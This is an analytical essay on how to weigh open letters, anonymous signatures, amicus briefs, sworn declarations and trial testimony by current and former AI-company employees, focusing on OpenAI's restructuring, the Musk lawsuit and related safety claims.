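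A more serious weakness is that outsiders have to trust the organisers. A journalist who doubted the list could interview the named half but could not check the rest, because the records no longer exist. The organisers do not work at the companies, so they have no obvious commercial reason to inflate the count, but they have to judge proof of employment from outside. Although Engadget reported that all the signatories had been verified as current employees, the FAQ also invited former ones, so readers cannot be certain whether a particular anonymous signatory was a current or former employee.

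Despite these limits, verified anonymity suited the letter's purpose. Its signatories accused the Pentagon of dividing the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. An OpenAI employee wondering whether people at Google agreed needed a reliable count more than a list of names. When Engadget counted, almost 400 of the signatories were from Google and the rest from OpenAI, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at almost a thousand.

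*Right to Warn* does not describe any check on its signatories and gives only two email addresses, one for general contact and one for the press. The best reason to believe that the six anonymous signatories were real is that seven people risked their reputations by signing alongside them under their own names, and in a group of thirteen they probably knew most of the others. That is a reasonable basis for trust in a small group of former colleagues, but not for a list of a thousand.

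Verified anonymity assures the public that an unnamed person is a real employee. The "verifiably anonymous" process that the signatories wanted from companies had a different purpose, which was to assure employees that nobody would identify them. These aims conflict to some extent, because an organiser who keeps records to convince the public gives employees more reason to worry about being identified.

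Neither the seven-sentence statement in "Pacing the Frontier" nor its list of signatories explains how the organisers checked employment. The best clue is a post by Roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, in which he said that he had signed under his real name and the organisers had decided it was "cooler" to list him as Roon. They therefore knew who was behind the pseudonym, so they must have been paying attention to at least the well-known signatories. They had also changed how his name appeared, apparently without asking him. This did him no harm, but a similar change could harm an employee who was relying on anonymity.

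### Anonymity as evidence of fear

A large share of anonymous signatures could be a sign that employees fear their company. The *Right to Warn* signatories write that some of them fear retaliation, and four of the five current employees who signed withheld their names. About half of the signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" also withheld theirs, and they were opposing something their own leaders might agree to. For "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, the share was 24%. Employees were more likely to withhold their names when a statement was less welcome to their employers, as fear of employers would produce.

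Three statements are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in other ways. "We Will Not Be Divided" was about the military, so some signatories may have worried more about the government or about abuse online than about a manager. Employees from abroad may not want to criticise the government that decides on their visas, though one Anthropic employee, Christian Ryan, identified himself as a foreign national in a comment on the "Pacing the Frontier" website. Others may dislike publicity, handle sensitive security work, or be unsure whether company policy lets them sign.

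"Pacing the Frontier" gives a rough idea of how common these other reasons are. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had little reason to fear trouble for agreeing with their management, yet nearly a quarter of all signatories withheld their names. Some of them worked at Google and Meta, which had not endorsed the statement. Comparing companies on the same list would be a better test than comparing statements, because everyone on the list signed the same text. If the anonymous share were much higher at Google and Meta than at Anthropic, fear of the employer would be a more likely explanation.

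If 60% of signatories who fear their employer withheld their names, and 25% of the others did so for different reasons, anonymity would raise the probability that a signatory is afraid from 50% to 71%, a likelihood ratio of 2.4.

But a signatory's fear does not prove that the company punishes critics. Staff may be afraid because of what happened elsewhere in the industry, as *Right to Warn* suggests. Suppose that at a company that punishes critics, 60% of signatories are afraid, and at one that does not, 40% are. With the same rates of anonymity, 46% of signatories withhold their names at the first company and 39% at the second. An anonymous signature then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.18 for the claim that the company punishes critics, which raises an even chance to 54%. Further anonymous signatures from the same workplace add less than this, because the signatories have probably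 heard the same stories.

How a company treats people who give their names is better evidence, but OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 still disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduced a note in which OpenAI's research leaders denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A jump in the anonymous share at OpenAI on the next petition its management supports would be a more useful sign of fear than July's 24%, because outsiders could compare it with an earlier figure from the same company.

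Anonymity also affects how strongly a signature indicates sincerity. An anonymous signatory takes much less of the risk that makes a named signature convincing, but usually cannot get the rewards of signing by name, such as a manager's approval or the respect of friends who have already signed. Given the pressure to sign the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023, a signature that nobody could see would have been better evidence that the person wanted Sam Altman back, even though it would have carried no risk.

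### Anonymous reports to company hotlines

Company hotlines offer the best large body of evidence on whether anonymous accusations are true, since investigators look into many of them and record the results. NAVEX, a compliance company that runs hotlines for thousands of employers, publishes benchmark figures every year. The figures vary, but in recent years investigators at a typical company have substantiated very roughly 35% of anonymous reports and somewhat under half of named ones. If the figure for named reports is 47%, the odds of substantiation are about 0.54 to 1 for an anonymous report and 0.89 to 1 for a named one, so anonymity is associated with odds about 40% lower. Applying that reduction to a claim that an outsider would believe at 50% from a named source would leave about 38%.

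Anonymous reporters are probably more truthful than the gap suggests. Investigators can ask a named employee for dates, documents and other witnesses. Many hotlines let anonymous reporters return with a case number to answer questions, but most reporters never do, so an investigator may record a true accusation as unsubstantiated for lack of evidence. The two groups may also be reporting different things, since people who accuse a senior manager have more reason to hide their names, and their accusations are harder to prove.

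Investigators are also more sceptical of anonymous reports from the start. In an experiment described in *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012), senior internal auditors found reports of wrongdoing less credible when they came through an anonymous channel. The cases were hypothetical, so the experiment does not show whether real investigations suffer. If auditors put less effort into reports they doubt, some of the gap in substantiation rates comes from the investigators rather than the reports.

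These figures apply only loosely to open letters. A hotline report normally makes a specific accusation to someone who can check the company's records, while the signatories of an open letter mostly express general views to a public that can check very little. More than a third of anonymous hotline reports are substantiated because an investigator can check them, which suggests that anonymity is less of a handicap when a claim is specific and somebody can test it.

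### Anonymous tips in court

American courts have considered the same problem in deciding when police may act on an anonymous tip. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, had received an unsigned letter claiming that Sue and Lance Gates sold drugs for a living. According to the letter, Sue would drive to Florida on 3 May and leave the car to be loaded with drugs, and Lance would fly down a few days later to drive it back. Police found that Lance had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for 5 May. Agents watched him take the flight, go to a hotel room registered to his wife, and set off north by car with a woman the next morning.

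The Supreme Court agreed that the letter alone was not enough for a search warrant, because nothing in it showed that its author was honest or how the author knew these things. But the police had confirmed much of it, and the majority gave weight to the confirmed details about "future actions of third parties ordinarily not easily predicted". A neighbour could know where the couple lived, but a person who knew their travel plans had probably learned them from the couple or someone close to them, and might also know about the drugs. The Court abandoned a stricter test that had treated the informant's honesty and source of knowledge as separate requirements, and asked judges to consider all the circumstances together. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that the letter's author had wrongly predicted that Sue would fly home.

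*Florida v. J.L.* (2000) limits this reasoning. An unknown caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular Miami bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found a young man in a plaid shirt there, searched him and found a gun. The Court unanimously held that the search was unlawful because, although the tip was true, the officers had no good reason to believe it before they searched. Anyone who could see the bus stop could have described the shirt, so the match was no evidence that the caller knew about the gun. The Court required a tip to be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", not only in identifying a person.

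In *Navarette v. California* (2014), a caller to the emergency number reported that a pickup truck had just run her off the road, and gave its model, licence plate and direction. Police found the truck roughly where they expected it and followed it for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving. They then stopped it and found marijuana. The Supreme Court upheld the stop by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the caller was reporting something she had just experienced, and that a liar would hesitate to use a system that records and can trace calls. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the officers had tested the suspicion of drunk driving by following the truck, and had found evidence against it.

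The rulings are about when police may act, which requires much less than proof. They are weak evidence of how often anonymous tips are accurate, because such cases normally reach the courts only when the police have found something. But the reasoning applies outside criminal law. Correct details count for more if few people could have known them, and they support an accusation only if someone who knows them is more likely to know about the alleged conduct.

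The majority's point about traceable calls also applies to verified anonymity. As long as the organisers of a letter know who signed, a person who invents an accusation risks discovery. Under a 24-hour deletion rule, that risk mostly ends after a day. The rule is sensible for a petition, where signatories only express support, but organisers who publish accusations by anonymous employees would need to keep a way to contact those employees.

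### Checkable claims and general ones

Reporters could have checked Kokotajlo's allegation about Microsoft's tests of Bing in India even if it had come from an unnamed OpenAI employee, because they could still have asked Microsoft about it. Platformer called the allegation his only specific complaint in the New York Times article. Microsoft's denial, and the reversal that two members of Congress later described, did not depend on who made it.

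His name did help before anyone had checked his claim. Readers knew he had worked on governance at OpenAI and could judge how likely he was to have heard about the board. They also knew he had a low opinion of the company and could allow for that. An anonymous source would have been easier to dismiss in June, but perhaps just as persuasive once Microsoft had changed its answer.

Confirmed private details make it more likely that an anonymous writer works at the company. Suppose the chance is even at first, and the writer gives a detail, such as the code name of an unannounced model, that an employee would get right 90% of the time and an outsider 10% of the time. If the detail proves correct, which is nine times as likely for an employee as for an outsider, the chance that the writer is an employee rises to 90%. A second correct detail of the same kind, if it is independent of the first,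 raises it to nearly 99%. The writer's name would then add little evidence of employment. But as in *Florida v. J.L.*, a code name does not show that the writer knows how the company tested the model. A detail about the testing itself, such as its start and end dates, would be better evidence of that.

The anonymity of six signatories barely weakens the claims about contracts in *Right to Warn*, because Vox had already published the OpenAI documents. It does more to weaken the claim that some signatories fear retaliation, because readers cannot ask the four current employees what they fear or which past cases they have in mind. Their anonymity adds little evidence of that fear beyond their own statement.

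Names matter most for general claims, because readers have no document to check and must rely on the signers' judgement. The 267 anonymous entries on "Pacing the Frontier" add little weight to the list, since at a correlation of 0.3 between signers, the 867 named people and the full 1,134 both count as about 3.3 independent witnesses. The Amazon employees who warned of damage "to democracy, our jobs, and the earth" made equally general claims anonymously. Jassy can learn from their letter that at least a thousand of his staff are worried, but he can't weigh their predictions without knowing which of them were in a position to know.

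## Former OpenAI employees' filings over the restructuring

In April 2025, two groups of former OpenAI employees opposed the company's planned restructuring in documents addressed to officials who could demand proof. One group of twelve offered an amicus brief to the federal judge hearing *Musk v. OpenAI*, and another group of ten joined a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

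OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, capped their returns, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. In December 2024 it announced that the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation and run the business itself, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that it needed to remove the nonprofit's controlling role to raise money. A $40 billion funding round depended on finishing the change by the end of 2025.

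Elon Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit mission. He wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he was trying to hurt a competitor of his own company, xAI. In counterclaims filed two days before the former employees' brief, OpenAI (2025) called his recent takeover bid a fake and asked the court to restrain him. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already refused to freeze the restructuring during the case but had set a jury trial for spring 2026.

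### What the twelve told the court

Lawrence Lessig filed the proposed brief on 11 April 2025. The signatories worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, and included former research and policy leads. They declared an interest in the case because nonprofit control had been a critical condition of their involvement with the company. If the nonprofit gave up its controlling role, they wrote, "that would fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025).

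The table sorts their main claims by how the signatories could have known them.

| Claim | Basis | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Executives repeatedly told staff that nonprofit control was important to the mission | Witnessed at work | Governance |
| At an all-hands meeting around the end of 2020, Altman called the nonprofit's oversight "critical" to putting safety and public benefit before short-term profit | Witnessed by those who worked there then | Governance, with safety as the reason |
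| OpenAI used its structure to recruit, and some people turned down Google or Anthropic because of it | Witnessed for their own decisions, secondhand for other people's | Recruitment and governance |
| Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit was in control and that profits were capped | Public record | Governance |
| Without nonprofit control, OpenAI could not credibly promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it | Inferred from shareholders' incentives | Governance |
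| Shareholders in control would want to race ahead, perhaps cutting corners on safety | Inferred from shareholders' incentives | Future safety practice |
| The change would breach the trust of employees and donors | Moral and legal judgement | Governance |

Six of the seven are mainly about governance or recruitment. The seventh is a forecast about safety work, which the signatories inferred from what shareholders want, so it did not require inside knowledge. They described how OpenAI presented its structure to them, but not how it tested models or how many people it assigned to safety.

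The claim about the 2020 meeting is the easiest to check, because it identifies a speaker and an approximate date, and many other people were present. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) quotes the signatories' account of it. *Not for Private Gain*, the letter to the attorneys general, gives employment dates for five of the twelve signatories. Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry worked at OpenAI throughout 2020, and Steven Adler joined that year. Daniel Kokotajlo did not join until 2022, so not all twelve signatories witnessed the meeting.

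The signatories know better than anyone why they joined OpenAI, but their reasons are poor evidence of why others did. People who joined because of the nonprofit were the most likely to sign a brief defending it, so the brief can't show what share of OpenAI's staff cared about the structure or had read the Charter, the 2018 document that sets out the company's principles.

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. As former insiders, the signatories could have said whether the company had ever planned for this, for example by deciding who would judge that a rival was close. They argued from incentives instead. Their argument is quite plausible, since shareholders who had funded OpenAI to compete would be unlikely to want it to hand its staff and computers to a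 rival.

OpenAI did not deny telling staff that nonprofit control mattered. Its spokesperson said only that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that the mission would stay the same. An outsider can therefore be nearly certain that the company's leaders presented nonprofit control to employees as a protection for safety. But the signatories offer little evidence that it protected safety in practice. The board's best-known use of its power, dismissing Altman, was reversed within days.

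### Markov's declaration

Todor Markov attached his own three-page declaration about Altman's honesty, starting with OpenAI's exit agreements. Markov wrote that Altman had denied knowing about the agreements, and that documents bearing Altman's signature then came to light. He concluded that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees". He also called the Charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people and did nothing to check OpenAI's growth.

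Markov could observe that the agreements existed and what Altman told staff about them, and anyone could later look at Altman's signature. But Markov had to infer that Altman had read and remembered what he signed, that his denial was therefore a lie, and that a person who lied about contracts was also insincere about the Charter. The inference about Altman's knowledge is reasonable but not certain, because chief executives sign many papers that lawyers put in front of them.

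Each step in Markov's argument adds uncertainty. If an outsider thinks it 80% likely that Altman knew what he had signed, 80% likely that his denial was deliberate if he knew, and 50% likely that someone who misled staff about contracts also misled them about the Charter, the chance that all three are true is 32%. These figures are invented, and the Charter could have been insincere for reasons unrelated to the contracts. Still, Markov uses his strongest language for the last step, where his evidence is weakest.

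Reuters and others reported that the former employees were backing Musk. Markov objected on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk" and that he wanted the nonprofit to keep control. He held OpenAI equity and worked at Anthropic, so he had interests on both sides.

### What the judge decided about the brief

On 1 May 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the former employees permission to file their amicus brief (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, 2025). She wrote that the proposed brief contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" she had to resolve for the motions to dismiss.

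The brief's factual claims added little, mainly because of the stage of the case. MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) reported that Lessig had filed the brief to oppose the defendants' motion to dismiss Musk's lawsuit. On such a motion, a judge assumes that the facts in the plaintiff's complaint are true and asks whether they would add up to a legal claim. The twelve former employees could confirm some of those facts, but the judge was already assuming them. Disputes about facts come later, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses.

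An amicus brief is also a poor way to introduce facts at any stage of a case. The parties choose witnesses, disclose them to each other and question them, and the rules of evidence limit what those witnesses may say. A disputed account of a meeting in an outsider's brief would reach the judge without those checks. Musk's lawyers could still call the former employees as witnesses.

Gonzalez Rogers had been more receptive to an outside brief a few months earlier. In December 2024 the advocacy group Encode asked to support Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the restructuring until the trial. OpenAI and Microsoft refused their consent, according to Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), but the judge accepted the brief. A court deciding such a request looks at facts and has to consider the public interest. Encode mostly argued about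 the risks to the public and had no first-hand knowledge of OpenAI. The former employees did, but they offered it at a stage when the judge had no use for it.

The judge refused the former employees' brief without finding whether their account was true. She would have refused it whether or not it was accurate, so the order has a likelihood ratio of 1 for every claim in the table above and is not evidence for or against any of them. Company defenders are therefore wrong to say that the court "rejected" the former employees' claims, and critics are wrong to cite the brief as court evidence. When Lessig filed the brief, Goldman explained that the judge could consider its arguments if she accepted it. By the time she refused it, the text was public and reporters had quoted it widely.

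### The letter to the attorneys general

Twelve days after Lessig filed the brief, more than 30 people signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) counts nine former OpenAI employees among them, and Page Hedley, whose name comes first in the letter, is a tenth. The other signers include law professors, nonprofit leaders, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

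These signatories wrote to officials with direct power over the plan. OpenAI held its charitable assets in California and was incorporated in Delaware, and it needed approval from both states' attorneys general. Anyone may write to an attorney general, whereas the twelve had to persuade a judge that they could help her with someone else's lawsuit. An office that supervises charities can also follow up by asking for documents.

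The signatories argue that a charity's directors owe a legal duty to its purpose, and that an attorney general can enforce that duty on the public's behalf. Under OpenAI's plan, the directors of the new company would have to consider shareholders' financial interests alongside the public benefit. If they struck the balance badly, only shareholders could sue, and shareholders would usually want more profit. The signatories add that no sale price could make up for the loss of control, because money would not buy the nonprofit the same influence over AGI. They compare the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

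None of this requires inside knowledge. The law professors could vouch for the legal argument, and most of the evidence about OpenAI's intentions comes from public statements by Altman and Greg Brockman.

Safety practice appears in a list of six charges, which the signatories use to answer a particular defence. OpenAI might say that humanity would be better off if it built AGI before its competitors did. They reply that its record makes this unconvincing, because it had:

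- reportedly made its testing less thorough;
- rushed safety tests to meet a release schedule;
- broken its promise of computing resources for safety;
- lobbied privately against regulation that it supported in public;
- sought vast new computing infrastructure, partly with US adversaries, while warning that the world might need less of it; and
- coerced departing staff into restrictive non-disparagement agreements.

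Half of the charges listed in the letter concern testing and resources, so it has more about safety practice than the brief does. But none of the ten former employees says they saw the conduct, and each charge rests on a source cited in a footnote. An outsider should judge the charges by checking those sources.

OpenAI responded that its nonprofit would be strengthened, and repeated its point about former employees who now worked at Anthropic. After Goldman's article appeared, the group behind the letter told Fortune that none of the letter's former OpenAI signatories worked at Anthropic. OpenAI seems to have reused a line from its response to the brief, where the line was true of Markov.

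### What the two offices required

On 5 May 2025, four days after the judge's order and twelve days after the letter became public, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. The company said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. It completed a revised restructuring on 28 October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation and received about 26% of its shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

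Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, published the terms on which she would not object. The main ones on control and safety are:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release.
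- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it.
- The company must give her office advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, reached an agreement with OpenAI on similar lines, including a commitment that it would remain in the state.

The letter's signatories got part of what they wanted. They had asked for the mission to take priority over every other goal, but the terms gave it priority only on safety and security. They also wanted investors' profits to stay capped, and the restructuring removed the caps. They believed AGI should belong to the nonprofit, but OpenAI's new contract with Microsoft extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI.

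The letter's influence is hard to judge. Jennings' office was reviewing the plan before the end of 2024, and a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had lobbied Bonta two weeks before the letter. Musk's lawsuit also threatened the plan. In September 2025 the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about ChatGPT's safety for children after reports of deaths among its users. Their concern may explain the attention to safety in the final terms better than the letter does. The former employees were probably one of several useful influences.

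The terms are weak evidence about how carefully OpenAI tested its models. A regulator would want a safety committee with the power to stop a release whether or not the company was careful, and neither office published a finding that OpenAI's testing had been poor. The terms did give outsiders something new to check, because a committee that can halt releases should have minutes showing what it reviewed and when it asked for changes.

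The foundation may not be able to do much with its powers. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury at the 2026 trial that the foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial began, and that they mostly gave out grants. Molo was arguing for his client, but payroll records would have exposed a false claim about hiring. The letter's signatories had specifically asked for a board with enough staff and money to oversee a company of thousands.

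### What came out at trial

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists Musk, Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, among the witnesses. On 7 May Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, to testify in person. She is almost certainly the Rosemary Campbell among the twelve signatories of the brief, which the same court had declined to read.

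A former OpenAI employee told the jury more about safety practice than the signatories had included in their brief. According to the Piedmont Exedra, a local newspaper, she said that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on products while she worked there. In 2024 she belonged to a team that prepared for the risks of AGI. At the end of that year she learned that the company would dissolve her team and disband the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. Members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left.

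An employee can directly witness the end of a team, but Campbell inferred that the mission would be "difficult to achieve" without the team's work and that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. OpenAI had broken up the Superalignment team in May 2024, so either the testimony or the newspaper's summary treated two events as one.

In cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked whether she understood that developing AI took huge amounts of computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". In the newspaper's account, the questioning covered her understanding of the business but not whether the teams had closed. The lack of a challenge on that point supports her claim, because OpenAI's lawyers had the company's records and would have wanted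 to expose a false claim. If they would challenge a false claim 80% of the time and a true one 30% of the time, the absence of a challenge has a likelihood ratio of 70 to 20, or 3.5, in favour of the claim. That would raise a 50% probability to 78%. A vague sentence in an open letter gets no such support when nobody disputes it.

The jury also watched parts of a recorded deposition by Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman. She said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and described resistance to oversight, repeated crises and complaints from senior leaders. When 747 employees signed the staff letter in November 2023, the board had told them almost none of this. McCauley added that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If those reports were accurate, some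 employees signed the letter after a call from the two men whose return it demanded. McCauley testified under oath, but her account of the calls was secondhand.

Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony by Sutskever, former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati and former director Helen Toner. CTV News reported that Molo, in his closing argument, reminded jurors that several witnesses had doubted Altman's candour or called him a liar. These witnesses had dealt with Altman directly, so they were better placed to judge his honesty than Markov, who relied on staff announcements and a signature. But their judgements are closely correlated, since most of them took part in or knew of the same events in 2023. Markov's evidence came from the exit agreements, so it adds more than another director's would. Musk's own credibility was also in question, because he did not give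 an unqualified yes when a lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

Expert witnesses gave less evidence about what OpenAI had done. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, answered questions that assumed Molo's version of the facts, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said no board should accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe. His answer is evidence about good governance, but it doesn't show that the review was skipped.

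Stuart Russell's testimony about the dangers of a race to AGI had a similar weakness. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* concluded that cross-examination had narrowed its relevance, because Musk's lawyers still had to tie the dangers to specific decisions by OpenAI. The judge called it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field. Russell had endorsed *Right to Warn* and signed the letter to the attorneys general, and those documents leave the same gap between a general danger and one company's conduct.

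On 18 May the nine jurors found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, including one against Microsoft for aiding OpenAI. The jury never reached the merits, as AM 870 The Answer noted, so the verdict neither supports nor undermines the former employees' account. The trial is useful to outsiders for its testimony, which witnesses gave under oath and subject to cross-examination.

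### Letter, brief, declaration and testimony

Former OpenAI staff made related claims in four forms, which differ in how much a careless or dishonest person risks.

| Form | Example | Personal knowledge | Penalty for falsehood | Chance of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | *Not for Private Gain* | Not required | A defamation suit, or damage to reputation | Replies in the press |
| Amicus brief | The twelve former employees | Not required | Court sanctions, mainly for the lawyer who signs | Written replies by the parties, if the judge accepts it |
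| Sworn declaration | Markov | Required if a court is to rely on it as evidence | Prosecution for perjury, with up to five years in prison | Opposing declarations, and questioning if the case gets that far |
| Cross-examined testimony | Campbell | Required, except for experts | Prosecution for perjury | Immediate questioning by the other side's lawyers |

As evidence, the twelve former employees' amicus brief is much closer to the letter to the attorneys general than to Campbell's testimony. A lawyer must make reasonable inquiries into the facts before signing such a brief, but the people it is filed for do not swear to it, and what the lawyer writes in it is not evidence.

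Markov's declaration carried more risk. Anyone who submits a declaration to a federal court normally has to sign it under penalty of perjury, so Markov could in principle have been prosecuted for giving a false account of what Altman told staff. The risk was much smaller for his inferences, such as his view that the Charter was a smoke screen, because a prosecutor would have to prove that he didn't believe them, which would be close to impossible. After the judge refused the brief, OpenAI's lawyers did not need to answer the declaration attached to it.

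The risk matters because it deters people with false stories more than people with true ones. As an invented example, suppose 40% of employees who saw a rushed safety test would say so in an open letter, and 10% of those who didn't would make the same claim from rumour or resentment. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the claim raises the probability that an employee saw a rushed test from 50% to 80%. If an oath and the prospect of hostile questions deter half of the true claims and nine-tenths of the false ones, the percentages fall to 20% and 1%, the ratio rises to 20, and the same claim raises the probability from 50% to 95%. The disadvantage in this example is that half of the true stories are no longer told.

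Courts hear from few employees, and the parties choose them. Musk's lawyers called Campbell because she would help his case, so her testimony is weak evidence of how many colleagues agreed with her. OpenAI could call its own witnesses, which partly corrects for this, but both sides chose their questions to win an argument about a charity's promises. Safety tests came up when they bore on whether Altman had misled the board, and nobody had a reason to ask Campbell how many days her colleagues got to test a model before its release.

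## How the claims compare with later records

Twelve claims in the collective statements, or in what signatories said around the time they published them, are specific enough to compare with later records. In the table, "confirmed" means that a document, or an admission by the company concerned, supports the claim. "Disputed" means that the people involved give incompatible accounts and nobody has published a record that shows which is correct. "Untested" means that no public evidence shows whether the claim is true.

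| Claim | Where signatories made it | What emerged | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements stop staff from raising concerns outside their company | *Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Leaked exit papers and a complaint to a regulator | Confirmed for OpenAI, untested for Google DeepMind |
| Whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts | *Right to Warn* | California passed a narrow exception in 2025 | Confirmed |
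| Companies in the industry have retaliated against staff | *Right to Warn* | Several dismissals, each with two explanations | Disputed |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without safety-board approval | Daniel Kokotajlo's interview, June 2024 | Microsoft denied it, then admitted it | Confirmed |
| OpenAI's employment agreements broke securities law | Complaint, July 2024 | OpenAI changed its paperwork | Untested |
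| OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to 16 | Kokotajlo's interview, August 2024 | No staffing records | Untested |
| OpenAI broke its promise of computing power for safety | *Not for Private Gain*, April 2025 | OpenAI restated the promise without figures | Disputed |
| OpenAI rushed safety tests to meet a release date | *Not for Private Gain* | Press accounts and a company denial | Disputed |
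| Leading developers believe they could be close to automating AI research | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Company leaders signed the statement | Confirmed as a belief |
| The most capable models are becoming harder to monitor | October 2026 letter | OpenAI's chief scientist had said the same | Confirmed by admission |
| The three dismissed researchers acted within OpenAI's rules | October 2026 letter | OpenAI says its investigation found otherwise | Disputed |
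| OpenAI's IT staff failed to remove Jasmine Wang's access to an executive's email | October 2026 letter | OpenAI did not address the request | Untested |

None of the twelve claims has been refuted. This gives the signatories only limited support, because only the company could refute most of the claims, and to do so it would have to publish personnel files, computing budgets or test schedules. A company has some reason to release records that help its case, but legal and competitive concerns give it reasons not to.

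### Exit agreements and the complaint of July 2024

In May 2024, Vox published OpenAI's departure papers, which gave employees 60 days to sign a release or lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down and he kept his equity.

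OpenAI told former staff on 23 May 2024 that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement clauses, except where the clauses also bound the company. By 31 July it had told five senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees and had sent a second notice that month. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan described these events in a letter that August and asked to see both notices.

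These events confirm that the clauses existed and that OpenAI withdrew them. But the *Right to Warn* signatories complained about confidentiality agreements, which OpenAI kept. Better evidence for their claim is the whistleblowers' complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and a letter about it dated 1 July 2024. In the letter, the whistleblowers objected to four terms: employees needed OpenAI's consent before going to federal authorities, they had to waive whistleblower rewards, the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and the agreements were themselves confidential.

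The consent requirement closely matches the claim in *Right to Warn*. If employees needed OpenAI's permission to take confidential information to a federal agency, they could freely raise concerns that depended on that information only within the company.

It is unclear whether the terms were illegal. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from hindering reports of possible securities violations to the commission, and the SEC has applied it to private companies. In September 2023, for example, it fined the energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff waive whistleblower rewards. At least one of the four terms was therefore the kind of term the SEC had already punished. But no order against OpenAI over its agreements seems to be public.

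OpenAI told the senators that its employee handbook now made clear that staff could report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked which would prevail if the handbook conflicted with a signed agreement. The question mattered because a court would normally give a signed contract more weight than a handbook the company can rewrite. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, thought that letters from senators were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*.

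### The Bing test in India

The best-supported claim was one Kokotajlo had only heard from others, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board approved it. Microsoft initially denied this but dropped its denial after further press questions, and by August 2024 Warren and Trahan were referring to its "admission".

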